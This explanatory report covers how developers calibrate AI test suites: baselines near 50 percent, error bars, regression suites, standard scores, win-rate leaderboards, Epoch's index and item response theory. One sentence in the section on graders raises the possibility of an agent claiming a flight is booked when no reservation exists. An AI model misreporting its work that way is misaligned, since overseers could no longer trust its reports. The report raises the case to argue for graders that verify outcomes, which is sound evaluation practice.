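# Calibrating AI test scores: why a baseline is set near 50 percent and what a score of 100 percent means

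## What a test suite for AI models measures

A test suite for an AI model is a fixed set of small tasks, each automatically graded pass or fail, whose results are combined into one score. Developers run the same suite on successive versions of a model to see whether it is improving. They can choose the tests so that one version, the baseline, passes about half of them and scores about 50 out of 100, which leaves room for later scores to rise or fall.

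### Checkpoints

These versions are usually checkpoints. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, over many steps, and a checkpoint is a copy of those numbers saved partway through. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* describes the routine use of checkpoints, which is to stop training and resume it later from the saved copy, possibly on different hardware. A checkpoint is also a working model, so the developer can test it.

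A good deal hangs on the result. Lambert, in *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, a 2026 lecture on how developers evaluate language models, counts the mix of training data, the training settings and the choice of which checkpoint ships among the decisions that rest on benchmark numbers. (A benchmark is a published suite that many developers share.)

The last checkpoint may not be the best one. In *Learning after Execution with Action-Specific Credit* (2026), the researchers scored their model at the start and after 25, 50, 75, 100 and 125 training iterations, on a development set called Dev-150. They kept checkpoint 100 because it beat checkpoint 125 on every measure they used for the choice. Only then did they use a second set, Final-945, which they had reserved for the final report. The order matters because the highest of six scores tends to be high partly by luck, and testing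 on a fresh set removes that luck.

Scores also vary between neighbouring checkpoints because of noise. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) found that accuracy on ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, varied over a range of 1.7 percentage points across the final 30 checkpoints of small models with a billion parameters. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an openly published family of language models, applied the same method to the last 50 checkpoints of an earlier model and dropped some benchmarks. One was BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, because models kept switching between the more common answer and the less common one.

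### Tests, graders and attempts

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, defines terms for the parts of an evaluation. A task has defined inputs and criteria for success. Each attempt at a task is a trial, and a grader is the logic that scores the attempt. In this report, a test is a small task whose grader returns only pass or fail.

The grader should check what the model did, which can differ from what the model reports. In Anthropic's example, an agent (a model that acts through software tools) is asked to book a flight. The agent may say that the flight is booked, but the grader has to check whether the reservation exists in the database. Graders of this kind, written in ordinary code, are fast and cheap to run and give the same result every time, but they can reject correct answers that don't exactly match the expected form. When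 Anthropic ran its model Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench, a benchmark about reproducing published research, the first score was 42 percent. One fault was a grader that required 96.124991… and rejected 96.12. The score rose to 95 percent after graders and tasks were repaired and the model was run with a less restrictive program around it.

That surrounding program, the scaffold, gives the model its tools and returns the results. *AI Measurement Science*, a Stanford textbook (Truong and Koyejo, 2025), describes the outcome of any evaluation as a table with a row for each system and a column for each test. For agents, the book makes each row a model together with its scaffold. A developer who compares two checkpoints therefore has to hold the scaffold fixed, or the difference in scores will reflect changes to both the model and the scaffold.

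The simplest entry in such a table is a 1 for a pass or a 0 for a failure, and a checkpoint's pass rate is the share of 1s in its row. If the baseline passes 100 of the 200 tests in a suite, its pass rate is 50 percent.

One attempt per test is unreliable because language models usually draw each word at random from a set of likely ones, so the same checkpoint can pass a test on one attempt and fail it on the next. Developers can instead run each test several times and record the share of attempts that passed. The suite's pass rate is then the average of these shares. Researchers call this figure pass@1, the chance of success on a single attempt.

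A baseline model that averages 50 percent might pass 100 of the 200 tests every time and the other 100 never, or it might have an even chance of passing each test. Running each test several times shows which is the case. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran a coding model called DeepSWE-preview ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from Python projects. With one of their two scaffolds, its average pass rate was 34.4 percent. They estimated that it would solve 52.9 percent of the tasks at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5 percent in all five. Much of its score came from tasks it solved only some of the time.

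### How precise the score is

The usual measure of precision is the standard error, the typical distance between an observed score and the score that an unlimited amount of testing would give. For a pass rate p on n tests, with one attempt at each, it is

SE = sqrt(p(1 − p)/n)

In the example, the standard error is sqrt(0.5 × 0.5/200) = 0.035, or about 3.5 points. A 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, so for the baseline's score of 50 it runs from about 43 to 57. The standard error is largest at 50 percent, but a baseline still belongs there because that is also where the score changes most for a given gain in ability.

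Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, divides this error into two parts. The first comes from the choice of tests, which he treats as a random draw from a much larger pool that the developer could have used. Another 200 tests might have been easier. The second comes from chance in the model's own attempts, and repeated attempts shrink only this part. In Miller's worked case, where the model's chance of passing varies evenly from 0 to 1 across the tests, the choice of tests accounts for a third of the variance and the attempts for two thirds. For the 200-test suite, four attempts per test would cut the standard error from 3.5 points to 2.5, but the developer would need more tests to bring it below 2.0, however many attempts the model made.

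Chance in the attempts has a sizable effect on scores in practice. Bjarnason and his co-authors tried twelve combinations of model, scaffold and temperature (the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words), with ten runs of each. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the temperature to zero, which in theory removes the randomness, did not help. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), their power analysis found that detecting a 2-point gain takes about 9 runs, and a 1-point gain about 36. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns against applying the 2.2-to-6.0-point range to other suites and recommends measuring the local spread first. Scores on smaller suites generally vary more: a run-to-run standard deviation of 1.5 points on 500 tests corresponds to about 2.4 points on 200 tests of the same kind. Question-and-answer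 benchmarks are often steadier. Lambert gives standard deviations from the Olmo 3 project that range from 0.22 points on MMLU, a broad exam in many subjects, to 1.48 on GPQA, a much smaller set of hard science questions.

A developer mostly wants to know whether a later checkpoint beats the baseline. Suppose the later checkpoint passes 110 of the 200 tests and scores 55. If the two scores came from separate sets of tests, the standard error of the difference would be about 5 points, as large as the gain itself. Because both checkpoints were run on the same tests, Miller recommends analyzing the difference on each test, which cancels much of the variation in difficulty. If the later checkpoint passed 20 tests that the baseline failed and failed 10 that the baseline passed, the standard error of the difference falls to about 2.7 points. The gain of 5 points is then 1.8 standard errors, which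 is suggestive but short of the conventional threshold of 1.96.

The formula assumes that the tests are independent, but tests that share a source are not. On DROP, a reading benchmark with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was about three times the naive one. Twenty tests drawn from one codebase likewise give less information than twenty independent tests. The formula also needs enough tests. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against using it below a few hundred, and a suite of 200 is near that limit. The choice of method hardly changes the interval for 100 passes out of 200, but it changes the interval a lot when nearly all tests pass or nearly all fail. For 200 passes out of 200, the formula gives an error of exactly zero, although a model with a true pass rate of 98.5 percent would pass all 200 tests about one time in twenty.

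### Software unit tests and capability tests

In ordinary programming, by contrast, every test is expected to pass. A software unit test is a short program that runs one piece of code and checks the result, for instance that a date function accepts 29 February in a leap year and rejects it in other years. Programmers write such tests for behaviour that the code must have. If 199 of 200 tests pass, a score of 99.5 percent, there is a bug in the code or a mistake in the failing test, and somebody has to fix it.

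In a capability test, a model attempts something it may not yet be able to do. Failures are normal, and they show the limits of its ability. If a checkpoint passes all 200 tests, the developer learns that it can do those 200 things, but not how much further its ability goes. The next checkpoint cannot score higher, even if it is far better.

In programming, a capability suite most closely resembles the unit tests a programmer writes before the code exists. They all fail at first, and the programmer's work is to make them pass. Anthropic similarly recommends that developers of AI products write tests for a planned capability before any model can pass them, and rerun the suite when a new model comes out.

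A test suite for AI models often contains software tests, which is a common source of confusion. SWE-bench Verified, for example, uses unit tests to grade each attempted repair. A repair passes only if it makes the failing tests succeed and breaks none of those that succeeded before. Each task therefore requires 100 percent of these unit tests to succeed, while a score of 50 percent across the 500 tasks means only that the model repairs half of the bugs.

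### From measuring progress to guarding against regressions

Anthropic separates capability evals from regression evals. Capability evals should start at a low pass rate, which leaves a team room to improve. Regression evals should stay near 100 percent, so that a drop reveals when something that used to work has stopped working. A capability suite with a high pass rate can "graduate" and become a regression suite without any change to its tests. Scores can rise quickly. According to Anthropic, the best models went from 40 percent to above 80 percent on SWE-bench Verified in a year. Some teams run both kinds of suite at once. Descript, which makes a video editor with a built-in agent, has one suite for quality and another for regressions.

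Suppose a later checkpoint passes 195 of the 200 tests. The suite can then measure little further progress, but it has become sensitive to regressions. The standard error at 97.5 percent is only 1.1 points, so a fall to 185 passes would be hard to attribute to chance, whereas a fall from 100 passes to 90 could easily be luck.

Even then, the software rule only partly applies. A unit test of ordinary code normally gives the same result every time, and one failure is enough to stop a release. A model that passes each of 200 tests with 99 percent reliability will fail two tests per run on average and pass all 200 only about 13 percent of the time. This is a reason to require nearly 100 percent from a regression suite, and to repeat a failed test before looking for the cause.

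A suite of 200 tests with a baseline score of 50 percent can detect both losses, on the 100 tests the baseline passes, and gains, on the 100 it fails, from the start. A later checkpoint that gains 15 tests and loses 15 others still scores 50 percent, so developers need to keep the result of each test as well as the total. Some of the 30 changes will be due to chance, and repeating the tests shows which.

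### Comparison with a group and comparison with a standard

A test score is meaningful only in comparison with something else. *Psychometrics in Behavioral Software Engineering* (2020), a guide to psychological measurement for researchers who study programmers, gives the example of a score of 38 on a test of debugging skill. In what psychologists call a criterion-referenced comparison, the score is matched to what a person with 38 points can do, which might be no more than opening the debugger. A norm-referenced comparison uses other developers' scores, so 38 is ordinary if the average is 42 but very low if the average is 400.

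A result can be compared with a fixed standard or with a group. Britain's theory test for car drivers uses a fixed standard. According to the government's page *Pass mark and test result*, a candidate needs 43 of 50 points in the multiple-choice part, regardless of how others do. A child's growth chart uses a group. The US health agency CDC explains in *What Are Clinical Growth Charts?* that a percentile is the share of a reference population that the child equals or exceeds. A child at the 50th percentile for height is in the middle of that population, but the percentile alone is not enough to determine whether the child is healthy.

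A regression suite measures a model against a fixed standard, as a driving test does, and its pass mark is close to 100 percent. A capability suite calibrated to a baseline compares a model with a reference group, as a growth chart does, though the group may be a single model. Miller takes a similar view of benchmark scores in general, arguing that they usually have no inherent meaning and make sense mainly beside the scores of other models. The baseline scores 50 percent because the developer chose tests that produce that score, so the number does not mean that the model has half the skill it needs. With 200 harder tests, the same checkpoint might have scored 20 percent. The list of the 100 tests it passed is meaningful without such a comparison, because each test is a small fixed standard that the model has met.

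## Setting the scale: baseline, mean and standard deviation

A baseline score of 50 can be a measurement, meaning that the baseline passed 100 of the 200 tests. It can also be a convention in which the developer assigns 50 to the baseline's result, whatever it is, so even a baseline that passes 190 tests can have a score of 50.

A developer can choose tests that the baseline passes half the time and also report results on a scale that puts the baseline at 50. The baseline's pass rate and scaled score are then both 50, but the two numbers can differ for other checkpoints. A new checkpoint that passes 130 of the 200 tests has a pass rate of 65 percent, but its scaled score might be 62.5 or 92, depending on how the developer sets the size of a point.

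### Standard scores

The usual way to assign scores is to measure the distance from a reference mean in standard deviations:

T = 50 + 10(x − mean)/SD

Here x is the number of tests that a checkpoint passes, and the mean and standard deviation (SD) come from a reference group. A result equal to the mean scores 50. Each SD above the mean adds 10 points, and each SD below it subtracts 10.

The formula comes from human testing. William McCall, an American educational psychologist, proposed the T-score in 1922, with twelve-year-old schoolchildren as the reference group. IQ scores use the same formula with different constants, usually a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so a person one standard deviation above the mean has an IQ of 115 or a T-score of 60. The constants are chosen for convenience. With a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, almost everyone in a normally distributed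 population scores between 20 and 80, and negative scores are very rare.

Publishers of human tests compute the mean and standard deviation from one large sample of people, so a T-score can also be read as a percentile. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a T-score of 62.5 is at about the 89th percentile. An AI model's score can't be read this way. Running one baseline many times gives a mean but no population of models to compare against, and the dozen earlier models that a developer has kept are not a random sample of any population.

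No AI laboratory appears to have published a document in which it norms its checkpoints to a mean of 50 with a set standard deviation. Such a scale would combine two separately documented practices, standard scores in human testing and fixed reference models on public leaderboards. The worked figures below are therefore arithmetic examples and do not describe any laboratory's practice.

### Which standard deviation to use

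If the baseline has an even chance of passing each test, the standard error of 3.5 points equals a run-to-run standard deviation of 7.07 tests. The new checkpoint passes 130 tests, 30 more than the baseline. That difference is 4.24 standard deviations, so the checkpoint scores 92. If the developer instead runs the suite on a group of earlier models and finds a standard deviation of 24 tests between them, the same difference is 1.25 standard deviations, and the checkpoint scores 62.5.

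| Source of the standard deviation | Size in tests | Score for 130 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs of a baseline with an even chance on every test | 7.07 | 92.4 |
| Repeated runs of a baseline whose chances vary evenly from 0 to 1 across the tests | 5.77 | 102.0 |
| Neighbouring checkpoints from one training run (assumed) | 12 | 75.0 |
| Models of different sizes and ages (assumed) | 24 | 62.5 |

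The run-to-run standard deviation is a poor unit for ability because the resulting score depends on how many tests the developer runs. With 800 tests of the same kind, a checkpoint that passes the same 65 percent would be 120 tests above the baseline. The run-to-run standard deviation would only double, to 14.1 tests, so the score would rise from 92 to 135 although the checkpoint is no better. The standard deviation between models would grow roughly in proportion to the number of tests, to about 96, so a score based on it would stay near 62.5.

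A more consistent baseline also inflates scores on the run-to-run scale. If the baseline passes the same 100 tests every time, its standard deviation is zero and the developer can't compute any later scores. A developer who wants scores between 0 and 100 must also cap any score above 100, such as the 102 in the table.

Run-to-run variation is the right measure for judging whether luck could explain the gain. Even for that purpose, a score of 92 exaggerates the evidence, because the gain of 30 tests is about 3.1 standard errors once the new checkpoint's own variation is included. It is sensible to use the spread between models as the unit and report the run-to-run variation as an error bar. On the scale with a standard deviation of 24 tests, the new checkpoint scores 62.5, plus or minus about 5.5 points at 95 percent confidence, if the developer has run the baseline often enough to know its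 mean well.

Developers usually have few models on which to measure the spread between models, so their estimate of it is imprecise. If the results are normally distributed, an observed standard deviation of 24 tests across ten models is compatible with a true value from about 16 to 44. The new checkpoint's score could then be anything from 57 to 68. The developer can still compare checkpoints if the standard deviation stays fixed, because the same error then affects all of them. Recomputing it whenever a model joins the group would change every past score.

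The group's mean may also differ from the baseline's result. If the ten models passed 88 tests on average, a baseline with 100 passes would score 55 on a true T-scale. To keep the baseline at 50, the developer has to use the baseline's result in place of the group's mean and take only the standard deviation from the group.

### Win rates against a fixed model

Public leaderboards for chatbots put a reference model at 50 more simply, by comparing every other model with it directly. In *AlpacaEval* (Li, Zhang, Dubois and colleagues, 2023), the tested model answers 805 instructions, and a second language model chooses between each answer and the reference model's answer to the same instruction. The win rate is the share of instructions on which this judge prefers the tested model, with identical answers counting half. A model compared with itself therefore gets 50 by definition, and nobody has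 to select tests to produce that score.

The reference on the original leaderboard was OpenAI's text-davinci-003. It scored 50.0 with a standard error of 0.0, while GPT-4 scored 95.3 and Alpaca-7b, a small open model, scored 26.5. The reference model's standard error is zero by definition, which doesn't mean that its ability is known exactly. Chance variation in its answers still affects every other model's score.

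The baseline also depends on the prompt, not just the model. In a later version of *AlpacaEval*, the baseline's win rate rose from 50 to 64 percent when its prompt asked for as much detail as possible, and fell to 23 percent when the prompt asked for concise answers, because the judge favored long answers. The developers responded with a length-controlled win rate, which uses a regression to estimate what the judge would have preferred if both answers had been equally long. With this correction, a model compared with itself still scores 50 percent. The correction also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers, from 0.93 to 0.98.

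Arena-Hard, which Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, present as a way for developers to tell their checkpoints apart, uses 500 difficult prompts that a pipeline selected from 200,000 user queries. The reference is GPT-4-0314, an early version of GPT-4. The judge sees each pair of answers twice, in both orders, and gives one of five verdicts from much better to much worse. The 1,000 verdicts for each model go into a Bradley-Terry model, a standard method for turning paired comparisons into ratings. It gives each model a strength s, and the chance that model A beats model B is

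s(A)/(s(A) + s(B))

The published score is this chance when the opponent is GPT-4-0314. GPT-4-0314 is the anchor, so it gets exactly 50.0, with no confidence interval. When Li and his co-authors published the leaderboard, a version of GPT-4 Turbo led with 82.6, Claude 3 Opus scored 60.4 and the smallest model scored 3.0.

Setting the baseline at 50 does not fix the other scores, which also depend on the judge. With GPT-4 Turbo as judge, the open model Yi-34B-Chat scored 23.1; with Claude 3 Opus as judge, it scored 46.6. With the same change of judge, Claude 3 Opus rose from 60.4 to 71.8, and another version of GPT-4 fell from 37.9 to 30.6. Li and colleagues found that the Claude judge tended not to rate one answer as much better than another, and sometimes missed small errors in code and mathematics. Like the standard deviation in a T-score, the judge influences how far from 50 a given difference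 in quality puts a model. A suite with automatic pass-or-fail graders avoids this dependence.

### Scales with two anchors

Another option is to fix two points and let the distance between them set the unit, as the Celsius scale does with the freezing and boiling points of water. *Apodex Discovery* (2026), a collection of research environments for AI models, puts every result on a scale from 0 to 1. The lower anchor is what a trivial method would achieve, such as a random guess or a default recipe. The upper anchor is the best result known to be attainable. Everything else follows from a straight line:

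score = (x − lower anchor)/(upper anchor − lower anchor)

If the trivial method passes none of the 200 tests and the best known system passes 180, the baseline with 100 passes scores 0.56 and the checkpoint with 130 scores 0.72. This calculation doesn't require a standard deviation. However, the upper anchor goes out of date when a better system appears, and the baseline scores 0.5 only if its number of passes is halfway between those of the trivial method and the best known system.

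RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks from the AI-testing nonprofit METR, sets its scale using two solutions to each task. The working but mediocre starting solution that comes with the task scores 0, and METR's own reference solution scores 1. A model that improves on the reference scores above 1.

METR later needed to convert these graded scores into a pass or fail. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) explains that the researchers set the pass mark for each of six tasks at the mean score of the people who had worked on it for seven to nine hours. A pass therefore means doing at least as well as that group's average after a working day. The paper acknowledges that the participants had access to AI tools, which may have raised their scores. The pass mark may therefore be higher than it would have been without those tools.

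### Epoch's fitted scale

All of these scales depend on a single suite or set of tasks. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, has a way to combine many benchmarks even when few models have taken all of them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, assume that each model has one capability, C, and that each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, a. The expected score is

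score = sigmoid(a × (C − D)), where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. When capability equals difficulty, the bracket is zero and the expected score is 50 percent. So if the baseline scores 50 percent on a suite, the suite's difficulty equals the baseline's capability. The curve is steepest at this point.

Solving the curve for a × (C − D), the slope times the gap between capability and difficulty, gives ln(p/(1 − p)), called the logit of the pass rate p. The baseline's pass rate of 50 percent has a logit of 0, and the new checkpoint's 65 percent has a logit of 0.62. How much capability this gain represents depends on the slope. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4 on Epoch's public index. WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 per index point, and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. A rise from 50 to 65 percent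 corresponds to about 8 index points on WeirdML but only 3 on ARC-AGI, so equal gains in pass rate on two benchmarks need not reflect equal gains in capability.

The data cannot determine where zero lies on the capability scale or how large a unit is. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves every difference C − D, and so every predicted score, unchanged. Halving every capability and difficulty while doubling every slope also leaves the predicted scores unchanged. Ho and colleagues therefore set the zero and the unit by convention, giving WinoGrande, an older benchmark of common-sense sentence puzzles, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. They fitted the other values to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The first GPT-4 has an estimated capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, which the formula converts to expected scores of 83 and 93 percent on WinoGrande.

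The public version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, uses a newer statistical fit and different conventions. The difficulties must add up to zero and the slopes must have a geometric mean of 1, so that no single benchmark fixes the scale. Epoch then stretches and shifts the result so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 and GPT-5 has 150:

index = 130 + 20 × (C − C of Claude 3.5 Sonnet)/(C of GPT-5 − C of Claude 3.5 Sonnet)

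In the older figures, Ho and his co-authors put the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1.81, so the 0.84 units between it and GPT-5 become 20 points. GPT-4 is 0.21 units below Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so it scores 125. As on the chatbot leaderboards, the two anchor models have no uncertainty in the index, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them.

Epoch also adjusts raw scores before the fit, which changes what 50 percent means. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, it rescales scores on multiple-choice benchmarks so that random guessing counts as zero. With four options, guessing earns 25 percent, so a raw score of 62.5 percent becomes 50. Epoch also lowers the maximum score for benchmarks with known errors. It treats 43 percent of the problems in the first three tiers of the original FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, as faulty, so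 57 percent is a full score and 28.5 percent is the halfway mark. A developer whose suite contains multiple-choice tests has to decide whether the baseline should score 50 percent on them before or after correcting for guessing.

A standard score depends on the reference group. In the capabilities that Ho and his co-authors list for 17 well-known models, GPT-5 is 0.14 units ahead of o3. The standard deviation of all 17 capabilities is 0.37, so the gap would be about 4 points on a T-scale. Among the top five models, the standard deviation is only 0.13, so the same gap would be about 11 points.

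### Norms from the human population

Any scale based on models has the drawback that its reference group keeps changing. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, call a population of models a very volatile reference point and propose the population of the world instead. They define the difficulty level of a test item as

L = −log_B(p)

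where p is the share of all people who would answer it correctly and B is the base of the logarithm. With a base of 10, an item that one person in ten can answer is at level 1, and an item that one in a thousand can answer is at level 3. There are separate scales for 18 kinds of demand, such as quantitative reasoning and the knowledge of particular fields, and the researchers estimate the base for each scale separately.

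Nobody has tested a representative sample of humanity on these items, so the researchers start from results for particular groups, including the pupils in the international school surveys PISA and TIMSS. They describe each group and the world population to a language model and ask it to estimate how the world population would do. They checked the method by predicting a whole sample's results from a subgroup's, and report low errors for the best version. That is encouraging, but extrapolating from a subgroup to the whole sample is a much smaller step than extrapolating from schoolchildren to all living adults.

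Ordinary human baselines also have problems. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Model Evaluations Need Rigorous and Transparent Human Baselines*, reviewed 113 of them and found shortcomings in how researchers collected and documented them. A human norm is also of limited use for comparing checkpoints. Two successive checkpoints may both be far above the average person on one scale and far below on another, and a logarithmic scale built to cover all of humanity measures the differences between them only coarsely. A human norm is better suited to telling an outsider what a baseline model can do. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a forum post, offers a compromise by fitting nine human groups, from average people to committees of experts, as extra test-takers on a scale like Epoch's.

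### When models outgrow the baseline

Raw scores on IQ tests also rose through much of the twentieth century, so publishers reset the average to 100 by testing a new sample every decade or two. AI models improve much faster. On the original *AlpacaEval* leaderboard, GPT-4 beat the reference on 95.3 percent of instructions, so a later model could gain at most 4.7 points.

On 3 January 2024, the developers replaced the baseline, text-davinci-003, with GPT-4 Turbo to make the benchmark harder and the metric better reflect the state of the art. In the same update, they replaced the judge and let the new one give degrees of preference instead of a simple choice. Ten weeks later, they made length-controlled win rates the default. A fall in a model's score between the old version and the new one could therefore come from the stronger baseline, the new judge or the new formula. Changing one part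 at a time, or scoring a set of models under every combination, would have made the cause clearer.

A stronger reference makes a comparison between answers harder, but it doesn't make a suite of pass-or-fail tests harder. If a checkpoint passes 195 of the 200 tests and the developer relabels that result as 50, a later checkpoint can pass only five more. On the scale with a standard deviation of 24 tests, those five are worth 2 points, so the highest possible score is 52. A developer who re-norms the scale therefore has to add new, harder tests to leave later checkpoints room to improve.

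Arena-Hard's figures show how changing the reference model would change the other scores. GPT-4 Turbo scores 82.6 against GPT-4-0314, which under the Bradley-Terry model means odds of 82.6 to 17.4, or 4.75 to 1. Dividing another model's odds against GPT-4-0314 by 4.75 gives its expected odds against GPT-4 Turbo, which can then be converted to a score.

| Model | Published score, reference GPT-4-0314 | Computed score, reference GPT-4 Turbo |
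|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 82.6 | 50.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo preview (0125) | 78.0 | 42.8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 60.4 | 24.3 |
| GPT-4-0314 | 50.0 | 17.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | 4.6 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 2B | 3.0 | 0.6 |

The gap between the two strongest models grows from 4.6 points to 7.2, while the gap between the two weakest shrinks from 1.6 to 0.4. The order stays the same, but only because of the Bradley-Terry assumption that a single strength explains every result. The judge compared each model only with GPT-4-0314, so direct comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo might give different results.

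The safest way to link an old scale to a new one is to run both baselines on both test suites. Suppose the old baseline passes 100 of the 200 old tests and the new baseline passes 170. On a harder suite, also of 200 tests, the old baseline passes 40 and the new one 100. The gap between the baselines is 1.73 logits on the old suite and 1.39 on the new. These estimates differ by about one standard error, so the two suites could well be measuring the same gap, and the developer can join the scales. A much larger disagreement would suggest that the new tests require different skills.

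Some maintainers keep the original baseline. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto* lists 72 models against the original GPT-4-0314, led by OpenAI's o1-mini with 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its scores can't be used interchangeably with those of the first leaderboard, even though both use the same baseline. GPT-4 Turbo has 0.68 on this list and had 82.6 out of 100 on the first. *AlpacaEval* seems to have been overtaken again. *What is AlpacaEval?*, a glossary entry by the software vendor Klu, describes it as stale, with no leaderboard update since December 2024 and so no frontier models from 2025 or 2026.

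Epoch's index is easier to maintain because new benchmarks can enter the fit without a new anchor. When a reader asked about re-basing in the comments on *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Epoch replied that its rough plan was to keep the values of 130 and 150 as it added benchmarks, but its current documentation leaves open a change of anchors. Even if the anchors stay the same, a model's value can shift slightly when Epoch adds results for other models, because it fits all the values together. Anyone who quotes a value therefore needs to give its date.

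### Objections to relative scores

One objection is Miller's point that benchmark scores usually have no inherent meaning. Epoch AI accepts this about its own index, calling the values "meaningless by themselves", but maintains that comparisons between models are meaningful. Those comparisons are enough for a developer who only wants to know whether training is helping. The objection matters more when someone treats scores from two suites as if they were on the same scale. If a developer norms a coding suite and a mathematics suite separately, the baseline scores 50 on both, but this doesn't show that it is equally good at both. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* has a similar limitation. Epoch scales its separate indices for fields such as mathematics to match the general one, and warns against using them to follow long-term trends in each field.

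Relative scores can be tied to something concrete. Epoch publishes curves that convert an index value back into the expected score on each benchmark. Ho and his co-authors also compared their capability scores with METR's time horizons, which measure how long people need for the tasks that a model can complete at a given success rate. Capability accounted for 85 percent of the variance in the logarithm of the horizon. They also suggest measuring in familiar steps, so that the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is one jump and o1-mini is half a jump above GPT-4. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Instruct* (2024) uses absolute ratings for answers to open-ended instructions, without a reference model, though a rating's meaning still depends on the rater's standards.

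Equal distances on the scale may not represent equal amounts of progress, because subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation cannot correct for the mix of tests. If 60 of the 200 tests depend on one skill, a checkpoint that learns this skill can gain 60 passes, which is 25 points on the scale when the standard deviation is 24 passes. Another checkpoint might improve just as much in a skill that only five tests require and gain at most five passes. Epoch's fitted scale reduces this problem by estimating difficulty and slope from many benchmarks, but it still depends on which benchmarks people choose to build.

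The other common objection, that one unusual baseline distorts everything, is stronger for some kinds of scale than for others. If all checkpoints take the same tests, a T-score is just the number of passes on a different scale, so an unusual baseline shifts every score by the same amount and cannot change their order. A lucky baseline run of 107 passes instead of the expected 100 would lower every later score by 2.9 points on the scale with a standard deviation of 24 tests. Averaging ten baseline runs would cut the typical error from this source to 0.9 points.

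Win rates are more vulnerable to the baseline's peculiarities, because a reference model with unusual strengths can make some opponents look worse than they are. Ho and his co-authors found that on SWE-bench Verified, Claude models did better than their overall capability predicted. On GeoBench, which tests image understanding, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. The length-controlled version of *AlpacaEval* can predict a model's win rate against other references, which gives a partial check, but direct comparisons with a second reference give a better one. In a pass-or-fail suite, the baseline's peculiarities can also affect scores if the developer keeps or drops tests according to whether the baseline passed them.

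## Why the baseline should score near 50 percent

The case for a baseline near 50 percent depends on what the suite is for and on how ability affects the chance of passing a test. It has four premises:

1. The suite exists to detect change from the baseline.
2. Change in either direction matters, so the suite has to show losses as well as gains.
3. As a model's ability rises, its chance p of passing a given test rises along an S-shaped curve.
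4. On that curve, the information that one attempt gives about ability is a² × p(1 − p), where a is the slope of the test's curve. This is greatest when p is 0.5.

If these premises hold, the developer should choose tests that the baseline has about an even chance of passing. The baseline will then score about 50 percent on the suite. A developer with a different purpose can reject the premises about change. The S-curve is an assumption about how models behave, and the formula for information follows from it by calculus.

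### Item response theory

Both the curve and the formula come from item response theory, the statistical theory of test questions, which researchers in human testing developed for exams. An "item" is a single question, or here a single test. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, an analysis of 11 benchmarks for language models, start from the simplest version, in which a model of ability θ passes a test of difficulty b with probability 1/(1 + e^(−(θ − b))). Adding a slope gives

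p = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

This is the same sigmoid that Epoch fits to whole benchmarks, so the chance of passing is again 50 percent when ability equals difficulty. Psychologists call the slope "discrimination", and when it is 1, ability is measured in logits.

To find the information in one attempt, start with the effect of a small gain in ability. The chance of passing rises by a × p(1 − p) for each unit of ability, which is the steepness of the curve at that point. The result of the attempt, a 1 or a 0, also varies by luck, with a variance of p(1 − p). Fisher information, the standard measure, is the steepness squared divided by the variance:

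I = (a × p(1 − p))² / (p(1 − p)) = a² × p(1 − p)

The product p(1 − p) equals 1/4 − (p − 1/2)², so it peaks at 1/4 when p = 0.5. The effects of ability and luck are both largest at 50 percent, but the effect of ability counts twice because it is squared. Truong and Koyejo give two extreme examples, asking a frontier model for 1 + 1 and asking a small model to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Anyone can predict both results, so observing them adds almost no information.

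If the tests are independent, their information can be summed, and the standard error of the estimated ability is about 1 divided by the square root of that sum. The table applies this to a suite of 200 tests with a slope of 1, assuming the baseline has the same chance of passing each test.

| Baseline's pass rate | Information per test, relative to the peak | Standard error of ability, in logits | Tests needed to match 200 at 50 percent |
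|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 0.14 | 200 |
| 30% or 70% | 84% | 0.15 | 238 |
| 15% or 85% | 51% | 0.20 | 392 |
| 5% or 95% | 19% | 0.32 | 1,053 |
| 1% or 99% | 4% | 0.71 | 5,051 |

A test gives the most information when the baseline scores near 50 percent, but information falls slowly on either side. Ndzomga (2026) points out in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* that it drops to half its maximum only at scores of about 15 and 85 percent. A developer whose baseline scores 42 or 61 percent therefore has no reason to rebuild the suite just to bring the score closer to 50.

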